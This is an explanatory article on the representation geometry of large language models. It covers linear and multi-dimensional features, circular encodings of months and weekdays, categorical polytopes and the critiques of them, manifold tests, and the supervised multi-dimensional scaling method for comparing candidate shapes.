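# Representation geometry in large language models: do concepts form circles, lines and clusters?

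## What does it mean for a concept to have a shape inside a language model?

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. At every step of the computation they hold long lists of numbers, and each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Representation geometry is the study of where those points lie. When only one thing in a text changes, such as the month it mentions, the points tend to move in an orderly way, and researchers have described the resulting patterns as lines, circles and clusters. Earlier work in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, mostly looked for a simpler pattern in which each concept has one direction in the space.

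### From a sentence to a point

"Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" is one of the prompts with which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, study how models handle time. The model first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table learned during training. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2, an early and small model, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information over from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write the update at token position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

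$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \Delta\text{attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \Delta\text{mlp}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability group, credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector's value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, a linear map converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

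We can now change only the date in the sentence. Attention lets the vector at "January" take in information from the "16th" before it, so the activation there can reflect the full date. If we run every date from 1 January to 31 December through the model, each layer gives 365 activations at the month's position, or 365 points. Tiblias and colleagues collect points in a similar way, but they also randomise the names and actions so that the pattern does not depend on one wording. A month's centroid is the average of all activations for dates in that month.

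Saying that "month of the year" has a shape is a claim about the distances among twelve centroids, each the average of the model's activations for one month. "Feature manifold" is the usual term for the curve, surface or set of points that activations occupy as a concept takes different values.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example "this token is a month name". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $f_i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation is the sum $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \dots$, where $x_{f_i}$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split this linear representation hypothesis into two claims:

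1. Features are one-dimensional.
2. Activations are sparse sums of features, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are active on any given input.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) puts both into one equation, $f(x) = Az(x)$. The columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions, and the list $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, all positive.

In the equation, $A$ can have more columns than the space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular, and superposition means storing extra features along these. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other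 three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rarely active features are seldom active at the same time.

The best-known evidence for directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This evidence is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. In some cases, the evidence from directions inside language models is stronger. For example, amplifying a single "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its output towards the bridge.

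The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). A single solid exception refutes the strong version, but no exception can refute the weak one, because its defender can always reply that this feature was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Claims about shape need the same detail, so anyone who says that months form a circle should also say in which model, at which layer and over which prompts.

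### Twelve months, four arrangements

Suppose each month has its own direction, as the one-dimensional picture suggests. If the twelve directions are perpendicular and equally strong, every month is the same distance from every other, so the geometry doesn't reflect the order of the months. If the months instead form a line, they all share one direction and differ in their position along it, from January at one end to December at the other.

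On a circle, neighboring months are 30 degrees apart, and December is next to January. Tiblias and colleagues measure distance on the circle by the straight chord between two points, $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$, where $\delta$ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of the year. Clusters don't preserve the order of the months. If the model groups months by season, December, January and February share one point, and the four seasons' points are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

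| Arrangement | Jan–Feb | Feb–Mar | Jan–Jul | Jan–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per month | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Line, one unit per month | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Clusters by season | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The overall scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The distance between January and December distinguishes a line from a circle. The distance between February and March distinguishes a circle from seasonal clusters, because neighbouring months are all equally close on a circle, but these two belong to different clusters. Real activations are noisy and match no row exactly. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), the method of Tiblias and colleagues, scores how far they depart from each row.

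The perpendicular arrangement in the first row is the easiest to get by chance. Ma and Wolfinger cite work by Golechha and others showing that even random, meaningless sets of concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. Engels and colleagues reported a much more specific pattern for both weekdays and months, a ring in calendar order.

### Two senses of "linear"

Does a circle of months contradict the linear representation hypothesis? It depends which half of the hypothesis one means. Write the activation for a month at angle $\theta$ as

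$$x(\theta) = c + r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular directions of length one, $r$ is the radius and $c$ is whatever all the months have in common. Every point lies in a flat plane, and a linear map recovers the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ without loss. In that sense the circle is linear.

The representation of the months is not one-dimensional, though. With January at angle zero, the reading along $u$ is 0.87 for both February and December. No other single direction works either, because the reading always rises for half the circle and falls for the other half. Engels and colleagues interpret their title in this way. The features they found are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

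Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the earlier definition conflated the two senses and that the mathematical one matters more. He requires that features in a linear representation combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle can meet both requirements because each point on it becomes a ray from the origin (allowing for a constant shift), where the angle gives the month and the distance along the ray gives the intensity. Olah expects most interpretability methods to need only small changes if features turn out to have several dimensions, but he thinks much of the field would have to start over if features don't combine by addition.

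Researchers disagree about whether the circle is evidence against the hypothesis's claim that features are one-dimensional. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that months can form an ordered circle when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are themselves one-dimensional. A circle on a plot therefore doesn't settle whether the underlying features are one-dimensional. The paper adds that the field still has no agreed formulation of the hypothesis.

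### The dimension of a curve and the room it needs

A circle is one-dimensional, since a single number, the angle, fixes a point on it, but it needs a space of at least two dimensions to lie in. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines these two quantities separately. A concept is a space $\mathcal{Z}$ of possible values, such as an interval for time or a circle for the calendar. A continuous map $\phi$ sends each value to a different point in activation space, and the image $\phi(\mathcal{Z})$ is the manifold. The manifold is a curve if $\mathcal{Z}$ is an interval and a closed loop if $\mathcal{Z}$ is a circle. The smallest flat subspace that contains it can have far more dimensions than $\mathcal{Z}$, because the curve can bend and twist.

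A concept's shape can have far fewer dimensions than the space it occupies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied a model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains, and found the count on a one-dimensional curve that winds through six dimensions. The paper describes the curve as resembling a helix in the first three dimensions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

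Olah suggests that curves wind this way because the extra bends help later layers distinguish neighbouring values. Neighbouring values on a smooth curve have nearly parallel activations, and the bends push them further apart. If he is right, an analyst who sees a clean circle in two dimensions and discards the other dimensions as noise may be losing part of the shape.

The definition also assumes that there is a curve. The twelve months give only twelve centroids, and the analyst interpolates any curve through them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the further belief that points between the centroids represent intermediate values of the concept. One can accept that the months form a ring and still doubt that a point halfway between two of them means anything.

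### Looking into thousands of dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first two or three components can then be plotted. Researchers usually write a template, vary one concept in it and run PCA on the activations, and curved arrangements often appear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) follows this method. PCA uses no labels, so the analyst does not specify in advance what to find, but the first components miss anything that changes the activations only weakly. If sentence length moves the activations more than the date does, the first components will show sentence length. Tiblias and colleagues warn of this failure when a concept's subspace does not line up with the directions of greatest variance.

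A linear probe, by contrast, starts from labels. It is a linear map $Wx + b$, trained on some activations to output the concept's value and then tested on others. Its accuracy depends heavily on how that value is expressed. If the months lie on a circle, a probe can recover the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ but not the month number. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case from a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for "black" against "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Good accuracy establishes only that the information is present in the activation. An intervention is needed to determine whether later layers use it.

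A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that can be trained without labels or a concept chosen in advance. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of directions in use. The design assumes one-dimensional features, but a circle needs two dimensions. Two dictionary directions could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for most months, which the penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will tend to learn many similar directions spread around the circle instead, and they search for circles by looking for such groups of directions. The character-counting curve fits this account. Ten SAE features cover different parts of the curve, with two or three active at a time, and together they closely reconstruct the average activations for 150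 different character counts.

### One concept's curve and the space as a whole

"Manifold" is used in two claims in this literature, which causes confusion. One is that the activations for a single concept lie on a curve. The other, much broader claim is that all of a model's representations together form one smooth, low-dimensional surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the broader claim on the input embeddings, the table of token vectors that a model uses before its first layer.

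The test for a manifold counts how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a gently curved manifold, the count grows like $r$ raised to the power of the manifold's dimension. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$ is then a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. An increase in slope as $r$ grows also rules out a fiber bundle, a looser structure that may have extra dimensions at close range but not further out.

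In all four models Robinson and colleagues tested, some tokens failed the manifold test: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. That is about one token in a thousand. A manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a few exceptions are enough in principle to rule one out, though they might not matter to someone who only wanted an approximation. The spread of the dimension estimates is harder to dismiss, because a single manifold would have one dimension, while the middle half of the small-scale estimates in Mistral 7B runs from 9 to 220. Robinson and colleagues concede that their test depends on an estimate of how sharply the surface may bend, so a very tightly curved manifold could also fail it.

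Findings about input embeddings may not hold for activations from later layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the transformer does organise its vectors onto a low-dimensional manifold from layer 1 onwards. Robinson and colleagues had argued that context cannot in general repair the irregularities, but their proof concerns sequences of separately embedded tokens, and they did not run their test on later layers. The evidence for a manifold consists mostly of estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which points vary locally. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a method for erasing concepts from activations, estimates an intrinsic dimension of 34–53 for activations in its sycophancy data, in spaces of 768 to 5,376 dimensions.

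Low numbers of this kind show that the activations fill little of the space, but not that they form a single smooth surface, since several joined pieces of different dimension would also give low numbers. The estimates are also fragile. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) found that an apparent difference between parts of speech reversed once the number of distinct words was held equal. It seems safer to assume a patchwork than a single surface. For this reason, *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026), which uses a map of a model's representations to choose training problems, builds that map region by region.

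Whether the representation space is a manifold does not determine whether the months form a circle. A ball with a wire attached is not a manifold at the joint, but the ball still contains circles. Even if the space were smooth, the centroids of the twelve months could be arranged on it in any order.

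## When is a shape more than several separate directions?

Two unrelated features can also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues use latitude and longitude as an example. If a model has one direction for each, the activations for place names spread over two dimensions but represent only two separate one-dimensional features. Anyone who claims that the months form a circle has to show that the circle doesn't split into separate one-dimensional features in the same way. Engels and colleagues define this kind of splitting using only where the points lie and how often each one occurs.

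### Splitting a feature into parts

They define a feature of dimension $d_f$ as a function $\mathbf{f}$ that maps each input in some subset of all inputs to a point in $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$, and they call the feature active on that subset. For example, "day of the week" is active on tokens that name a day, and it might map each of them to a point in the plane. These points then have a probability distribution, which depends on how often each day appears in ordinary text.

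The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ turn its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$,

$$R\,\mathbf{f} + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

whose joint distribution $p(a,b)$ satisfies at least one of two conditions:

1. It is separable, meaning that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Knowing $a$ then gives no information about $b$.
2. It is a mixture, meaning that $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, where the two distributions never overlap. The term $\delta(b)$ puts $b$ at exactly zero, so on a share $w$ of the inputs only $a$ is in use.

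If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly. Even latitude and longitude fail the first one for real towns, because at 35 degrees south there is land at only a few longitudes. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility with two numbers. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(a;b)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing $a$ tells us about $b$, and the minimum runs over all rotations. It is zero for a separable feature. The mixture index is

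$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\right)$$

In the plane, this amounts to laying a thin straight band across the points and moving it until it contains the largest possible share of them. The square root measures how far the points typically lie from the middle of the band. The band extends $\epsilon$ times that distance on each side, and Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. A high $M_\epsilon$ means that one coordinate is often close to zero while the feature is active. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

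Both numbers are easy to estimate for points in a plane. Engels and colleagues try 1,000 rotation angles, sort the points into a 40 by 40 grid at each angle, and take the lowest mutual information. They place the band using gradient descent, which adjusts its angle and position in small steps. In a test on artificial data, the band contained 63.96% of the points in one cloud, which they classed as a likely mixture, and 17.84% in another, which they classed as irreducible.

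### A cloud, a set of corners and a circle

A Gaussian cloud, the bell curve in several dimensions, is separable. It may look like a tilted ellipse, with high values on one axis going with high values on the other, but rotating the axes to line up with the ellipse removes this dependence. This is why the definition allows a rotation. The mixture index for a Gaussian is only about 0.08, the chance that a bell-curve variable falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of its mean. Judged by that index alone, the cloud would look irreducible.

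One-hot categories are a mixture. Each of $k$ categories has its own axis, so an input in category 3 has a one on the third axis and zeros elsewhere. Engels and colleagues suggest dog breeds as a natural example. The points are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If $b$ is the coordinate on any one axis, it is zero for every input outside that axis's category. When the categories are equally common, the mixture index is $(k-1)/k$, or 0.86 for the seven days of the week.

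Points spread evenly around a circle are neither separable nor a mixture. Their position along one axis leaves only two possible positions along the other, so the coordinates aren't independent, and this remains true however the axes are rotated. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, which together have zero probability, so no coordinate is exactly zero on a noticeable share of inputs. The mixture index is still above zero because it includes points in a narrow band around a line. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a band just inside the circle's edge contains about 22% of the circle, because the curve there runs nearly parallel to the band.

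The weekdays are an awkward case because there are only seven of them. A line through the points for Monday and Tuesday puts two sevenths of the inputs at exactly $b = 0$, so seven exact points always count as a mixture if the formula is read literally, even when they lie neatly on a circle. The index works better here than the yes-or-no definition, because seven points score 0.29 on a ring and 0.86 on a simplex. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their weekdays mostly sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. They say that points in the gaps would lower the index further, and they also looked for such points using times of day.

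The definition applies to a distribution, so the same set of possible points can be reducible on one body of text and irreducible on another. If two one-dimensional features always changed together in the available data, they would look like one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues accept that the definition is purely statistical. They considered an alternative based on whether one can split a representation without changing the model's answers, but it would have required a particular set of prompts for every concept, which ruled out an open-ended search.

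### Searching for rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The search relies on the tendency of an SAE's dictionary to cover a circle with many similar directions, which Engels and colleagues confirmed in a small experiment. When they trained an SAE with two directions on points from one circle, it had to use both for every point. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at a time. Their method looks for such families of directions:

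1. Measure the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, for pairs of directions in the dictionary, and group similar ones into clusters. In the simplest version, two directions are linked if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and a cluster is everything one can reach through links. Directions on opposite sides of a ring can thus join the same cluster through the directions between them.
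2. Run activations through the SAE but keep only the directions in one cluster, setting all others to zero. This leaves the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. Ignore inputs on which no direction in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to these partial activations and look for irreducible shapes, either by eye or with the two indices.

On artificial data containing two circles in separate planes, the method recovered both almost exactly.

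Engels and colleagues sorted the about 25,000 directions of an existing SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. They inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye and found three striking ones, in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lie in order around a circle. The circle is usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component reflects how strongly the feature is present, which also appears as the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

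They then scored all 1,000 clusters. Each score averages over four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on), and the ranking multiplies $S$ by $1 - M_\epsilon$. Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. These are high ranks, but they had already picked out the three clusters by eye, and none of the eight clusters ranked above weekdays showed anything as clear. The ranking also depends on how they combined the indices. When they instead ranked the clusters separately by each index and scored each cluster by the better of its two ranks, weekdays and years rose to 8th and 12th but months dropped to 105th.

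The layer 8 SAE for Mistral 7B has 65,536 directions, too many for the same clustering algorithm. The simpler linking method, with a similarity threshold of 0.5, gave about 2,700 clusters, of which about 2,000 were inspected. Days and months again formed circles in order, with tokens for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and tokens for "winter" between December and January. The weekday cluster appears over a fair range of thresholds, but everything merges into one cluster if the threshold is too low, and every direction stays separate if it is too high.

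Engels and colleagues found no other clearly irreducible and interpretable feature in Mistral 7B, and they don't know why there were so few. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. Later searches with SAEs are relevant here, as are the experiments in which Engels and colleagues edited the circles and saw the model's answers change.

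Whatever their number, irreducible features require a change to the theory of superposition. Engels and colleagues replace the sum of directions with

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i V_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

where each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is an irreducible feature with few dimensions, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to all the others. They also prove that a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least

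$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\,e^{C (d/d_{\max}^2)\,\delta^2}$$

such subspaces, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest feature dimension, $\delta$ is how far from perpendicular they may be, and $C$ is a constant. The number is still exponential in $d$, but doubling the dimension of the features divides the exponent by four. The upper bound they prove is much higher, so nobody knows how steep the true cost is. If it is close to the lower bound, extra dimensions are expensive, and a ring for the weekdays, which needs two, has a clear advantage over a simplex, which needs six.

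### Categories as the corners of a polytope

Mammals, birds and fish have no natural order, unlike weekdays, whose order a ring can preserve. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a more specific account of how models represent such categories than a separate direction for each. It studies the model's last step rather than activations in the middle layers. In that step, each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector, its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation.

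Before measuring any angle, Park and colleagues whiten the unembeddings by subtracting the average vector, then stretching and rotating the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. $g(y)$ denotes the result. Whitening determines which vectors count as perpendicular. They justify it with earlier work arguing that concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a word and its gender, should be perpendicular, and that whitening roughly achieves this.

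Suppose now that some vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents "the next word is an animal". Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour "dog" over "cat", because then it would represent more than animals. The addition changes the log-odds between two tokens by

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$$

and for any two animal words this must be zero. So all animal words have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and by a similar argument all other words share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues use the first value to give $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ a length as well as a direction. A categorical concept such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} is then the polytope, or flat-sided solid, whose corners are the four vectors.

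If the model can give the categories any set of probabilities, the polytope must be a simplex. Three vectors on one line, for example, wouldn't allow every set of probabilities, because moving along the line couldn't raise the probability of one category without changing the odds between the other two.

The same reasoning applies to hierarchies. Raising the probability of animals shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against another animal, and Park and colleagues prove that this makes $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$. The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector. The vector for "bird" also contains the "animal" vector, so "mammal" and "bird" should point in somewhat similar directions.

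They tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and found much the same in LLaMA-3-8B. The concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy. Of these, 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. In theory, the concept's words should score 1 and all other words 0. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine between each parent concept's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was also close to 0, as predicted.

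They also added the plant-to-animal vector to final activations. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06. As the formula above implies, each change is a dot product between fixed vectors and doesn't depend on the text, so this measures the geometry again rather than testing behaviour. The reptile-mammal changes also have a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds change by a factor of three or more for many individual pairs of words.

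### The same pattern for nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both patterns are trivial results of whitening and high dimension. The post reruns the code of Park and colleagues with the same settings on three kinds of material for which the theory predicts nothing. In a set of emotion words, joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, formed simplices just as the animals had. A matrix of random, untrained unembeddings also gave perpendicular vectors and polytopes for the animal categories.

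A made-up example shows how this can happen regardless of what the words mean. Six tokens, $a$ to $f$, have whitened vectors that are all perpendicular and of length one. Tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ are labelled "bleggs", and $a$ is also labelled a "lant", a kind of blegg. Under the length rule of Park and colleagues, the vector for "blegg" is the average $(a+b+c)/3$ and the vector for "lant" is $a$. Their dot product is 1/3, and the squared length of "blegg" is also 1/3, so "blegg" is perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg", exactly as for animals and mammals. (The post adds the three vectors, which breaks the relation, but averaging them instead restores it and leaves the argument intact.) Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02 in size, so the relation would still hold approximately.

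In an online reply, Park pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the value expected by chance. This fits the theory, in which joy and sadness are siblings that share an emotion component, although the critics expected opposites to have a negative cosine.

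He also agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper adds two. The first gives each concept a random parent, and the cosine is then far from 0, which answers the simplest form of the objection. If the child and parent vectors were unrelated, meaning perpendicular, and had equal length, the cosine between the parent and child-minus-parent would be about −0.71, because the difference contains the parent with a minus sign. The cosine is 0 only when the projection of the child's vector onto the parent's equals the parent's vector.

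But the bleggs satisfy that too, because every lant is on the list of bleggs. The second baseline addresses this by shuffling the unembeddings, so each word receives another word's vector while the lists stay the same. With all words included, the shuffled concepts were as perpendicular as the real ones, which supports the critics. Park and colleagues also prove that nested lists of random vectors behave this way. They then estimated every concept from its own random 70% of words, so the child's list was no longer contained in the parent's. The real concepts stayed near 0, and the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2.

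This last comparison is the most important evidence, and the size of the drop supports it. If we use plain averages and suppose that a child has half its parent's words, losing 30% of the overlap should move the cosine for random vectors to about −0.24. So shared words alone can explain the result for the shuffled concepts, but the real concepts have something else in common. However, this result holds only after whitening. When Park and colleagues used ordinary angles between the unembeddings, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

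*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that successive principal components separate the branches of a WordNet tree from coarse to fine, both in simple word vectors and in language models. It argues that this pattern need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. Park and colleagues looked only at the last step and at concepts expressed by single tokens, so their work leaves open whether the pattern extends to the residual stream. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the intermediate layers and includes names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, which it places under baseball player.

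### Why a few points nearly always form a simplex

In his reply, Park defends the right angles much more than the simplices. He says the paper's contribution on simplices was to give vectors a length, so that polytopes make sense, and he doesn't dispute that nonsense categories form them too. That would be hard to dispute, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, four points with any randomness in them will practically never lie in one plane, and even five hundred such points will practically always form a simplex.

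The simplex will even look regular, because random vectors of length one are nearly perpendicular. The distance between any two is close to $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which is the value for "one direction per month" in the table of month arrangements. In 2,048 dimensions, the distance typically deviates from this value by about 1%. Separate directions and random vectors therefore both appear in a plot as well-separated, evenly spaced clusters. The definition from Engels and colleagues is consistent with this, since it classes a simplex as a mixture and hence as reducible.

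If an analyst averages the activations for each season and finds four equally distant points, that isn't evidence that seasons form clusters, because four arbitrary groups of dates would probably give the same picture. A better test is to compute one centroid per month and check whether January is closer to February than February is to March, which would be evidence of grouping. Testing held-out members also helps distinguish real groups from arbitrary ones. When Park and colleagues shuffled their data, a concept's held-out words projected near 0 instead of near 1, so a list of unrelated words can have its own corner of a simplex without new members landing there.

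A tree of unequal distances between clusters is also more than a list of separate directions, even though each group of siblings in the tree is just another simplex on its own. With Gemma's real unembeddings, concepts that are close together in WordNet, such as siblings under one parent, have similar vectors. After shuffling the unembeddings, siblings are nearly perpendicular, and only a concept and its own ancestors remain similar, because they share words.

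A ring is stronger evidence than a simplex, but a flat picture of one can still mislead. Seven perpendicular weekday vectors can be projected onto a plane as a perfect heptagon with the days in any order, so the evidence lies in the order rather than the ring itself. The calendar order is one of 360 possible orders for seven days (counting rotations and mirror images as the same) and one of almost 20 million for twelve months. Engels and colleagues looked at several planes for each cluster, which raises the chance of finding the calendar order by luck, but nowhere near enough to explain the months.

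## How can one test whether activations form a circle, a line or clusters?

A plot that shows the months in calendar order around a ring is good evidence that their arrangement isn't random, but it doesn't measure how much better a ring fits than a horseshoe or four seasonal clusters. Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) allows that comparison. The analyst chooses the candidate shapes in advance, fits a linear map from the activations to each shape, and measures the error on held-out activations.

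### Shapes as distances

The procedure starts by labelling every prompt. In the calendar task of Tiblias and colleagues, each prompt names three people who did the same thing on different dates and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The label $y$ is the correct person's date, rescaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. The activations come from one layer at a time and one of three positions: the last token of the date, the last token of the prompt, or the name the model answers with.

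A candidate shape is a rule that takes two labels and returns how far apart their activations should be. Tiblias and colleagues use seven such rules. In the table, $\delta = y_i - y_j$ is the difference between two labels and $M$ is the largest label.

| Candidate shape | Ideal distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ |
|---|---|
| Line | $\lvert\delta\rvert$ |
| Logarithmic line | $\lvert\log y_i - \log y_j\rvert$ |
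| Semicircle | $2\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}\lvert\delta\rvert)$ |
| Logarithmic semicircle | $2\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}\lvert\log y_i - \log y_j\rvert)$ |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\lvert\delta\rvert, 1-\lvert\delta\rvert))$ |
| Discrete circle | $\min(\lvert\delta\rvert, M+1-\lvert\delta\rvert)$ |
| Clusters | 0 if $y_i = y_j$, otherwise 1 |

On the logarithmic line, pairs of values with the same ratio are the same distance apart, so one day is as far from two days as one year is from two years. The semicircle is a line bent into half a circle, so its ends are one diameter apart. On the discrete circle, distance is the number of steps between two labels around a clock face, taking the shorter direction, so the labels must be whole numbers, such as 0 to 11 for the months.

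### From distances to a score

Ideally, one would now search for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for prompt $i$. Minimising this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues replace it with a problem that has a closed solution. They first work out where the points of the ideal shape would lie, and then fit an ordinary regression from the activations to those points.

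1. Put the squared ideal distances in a table, $D_{ij} = d(y_i,y_j)^2$.
2. Subtract the mean of each row and column and multiply by $-\frac12$. In matrix form this is $B = -\frac12 HDH$ with $H = I - \frac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The step is known as double centring. It turns squared distances into the dot products that the points would have if one measured them from their common centre.
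3. Decompose $B$ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, $B = V\Lambda V^\top$, and keep the $m$ largest. The rows of $Y = V_m\Lambda_m^{1/2}$ are the ideal points in $m$ dimensions. Steps 1 to 3 are classical multi-dimensional scaling, a method for drawing a map from a table of distances. Tiblias and colleagues set $m$ to 3.
4. Centre the activations and the ideal points, giving $X_c$ and $Y_c$, and compute
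$$W = Y_c^\top X_c\,(X_c^\top X_c + \alpha I)^{-1}$$
This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in $W$. The penalty $\alpha$ is 0.1 throughout.
5. Apply $W$ to held-out activations $\hat{x}$ and compute the stress
$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W\hat{x}_i - W\hat{x}_j\rVert - \hat{d}_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat{d}_{ij}^{\,2}}$$
where $\hat{d}_{ij}$ is the ideal distance between the two held-out labels.
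6. Repeat for every shape, layer and position.

Dividing by the ideal distances makes the size of a shape irrelevant, so one can compare a circle of radius 1 with a line of length 1. Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, where $S$ is the stress, so a higher score means a better fit. Scores of 2 and 3 correspond to stresses of about 0.14 and 0.05.

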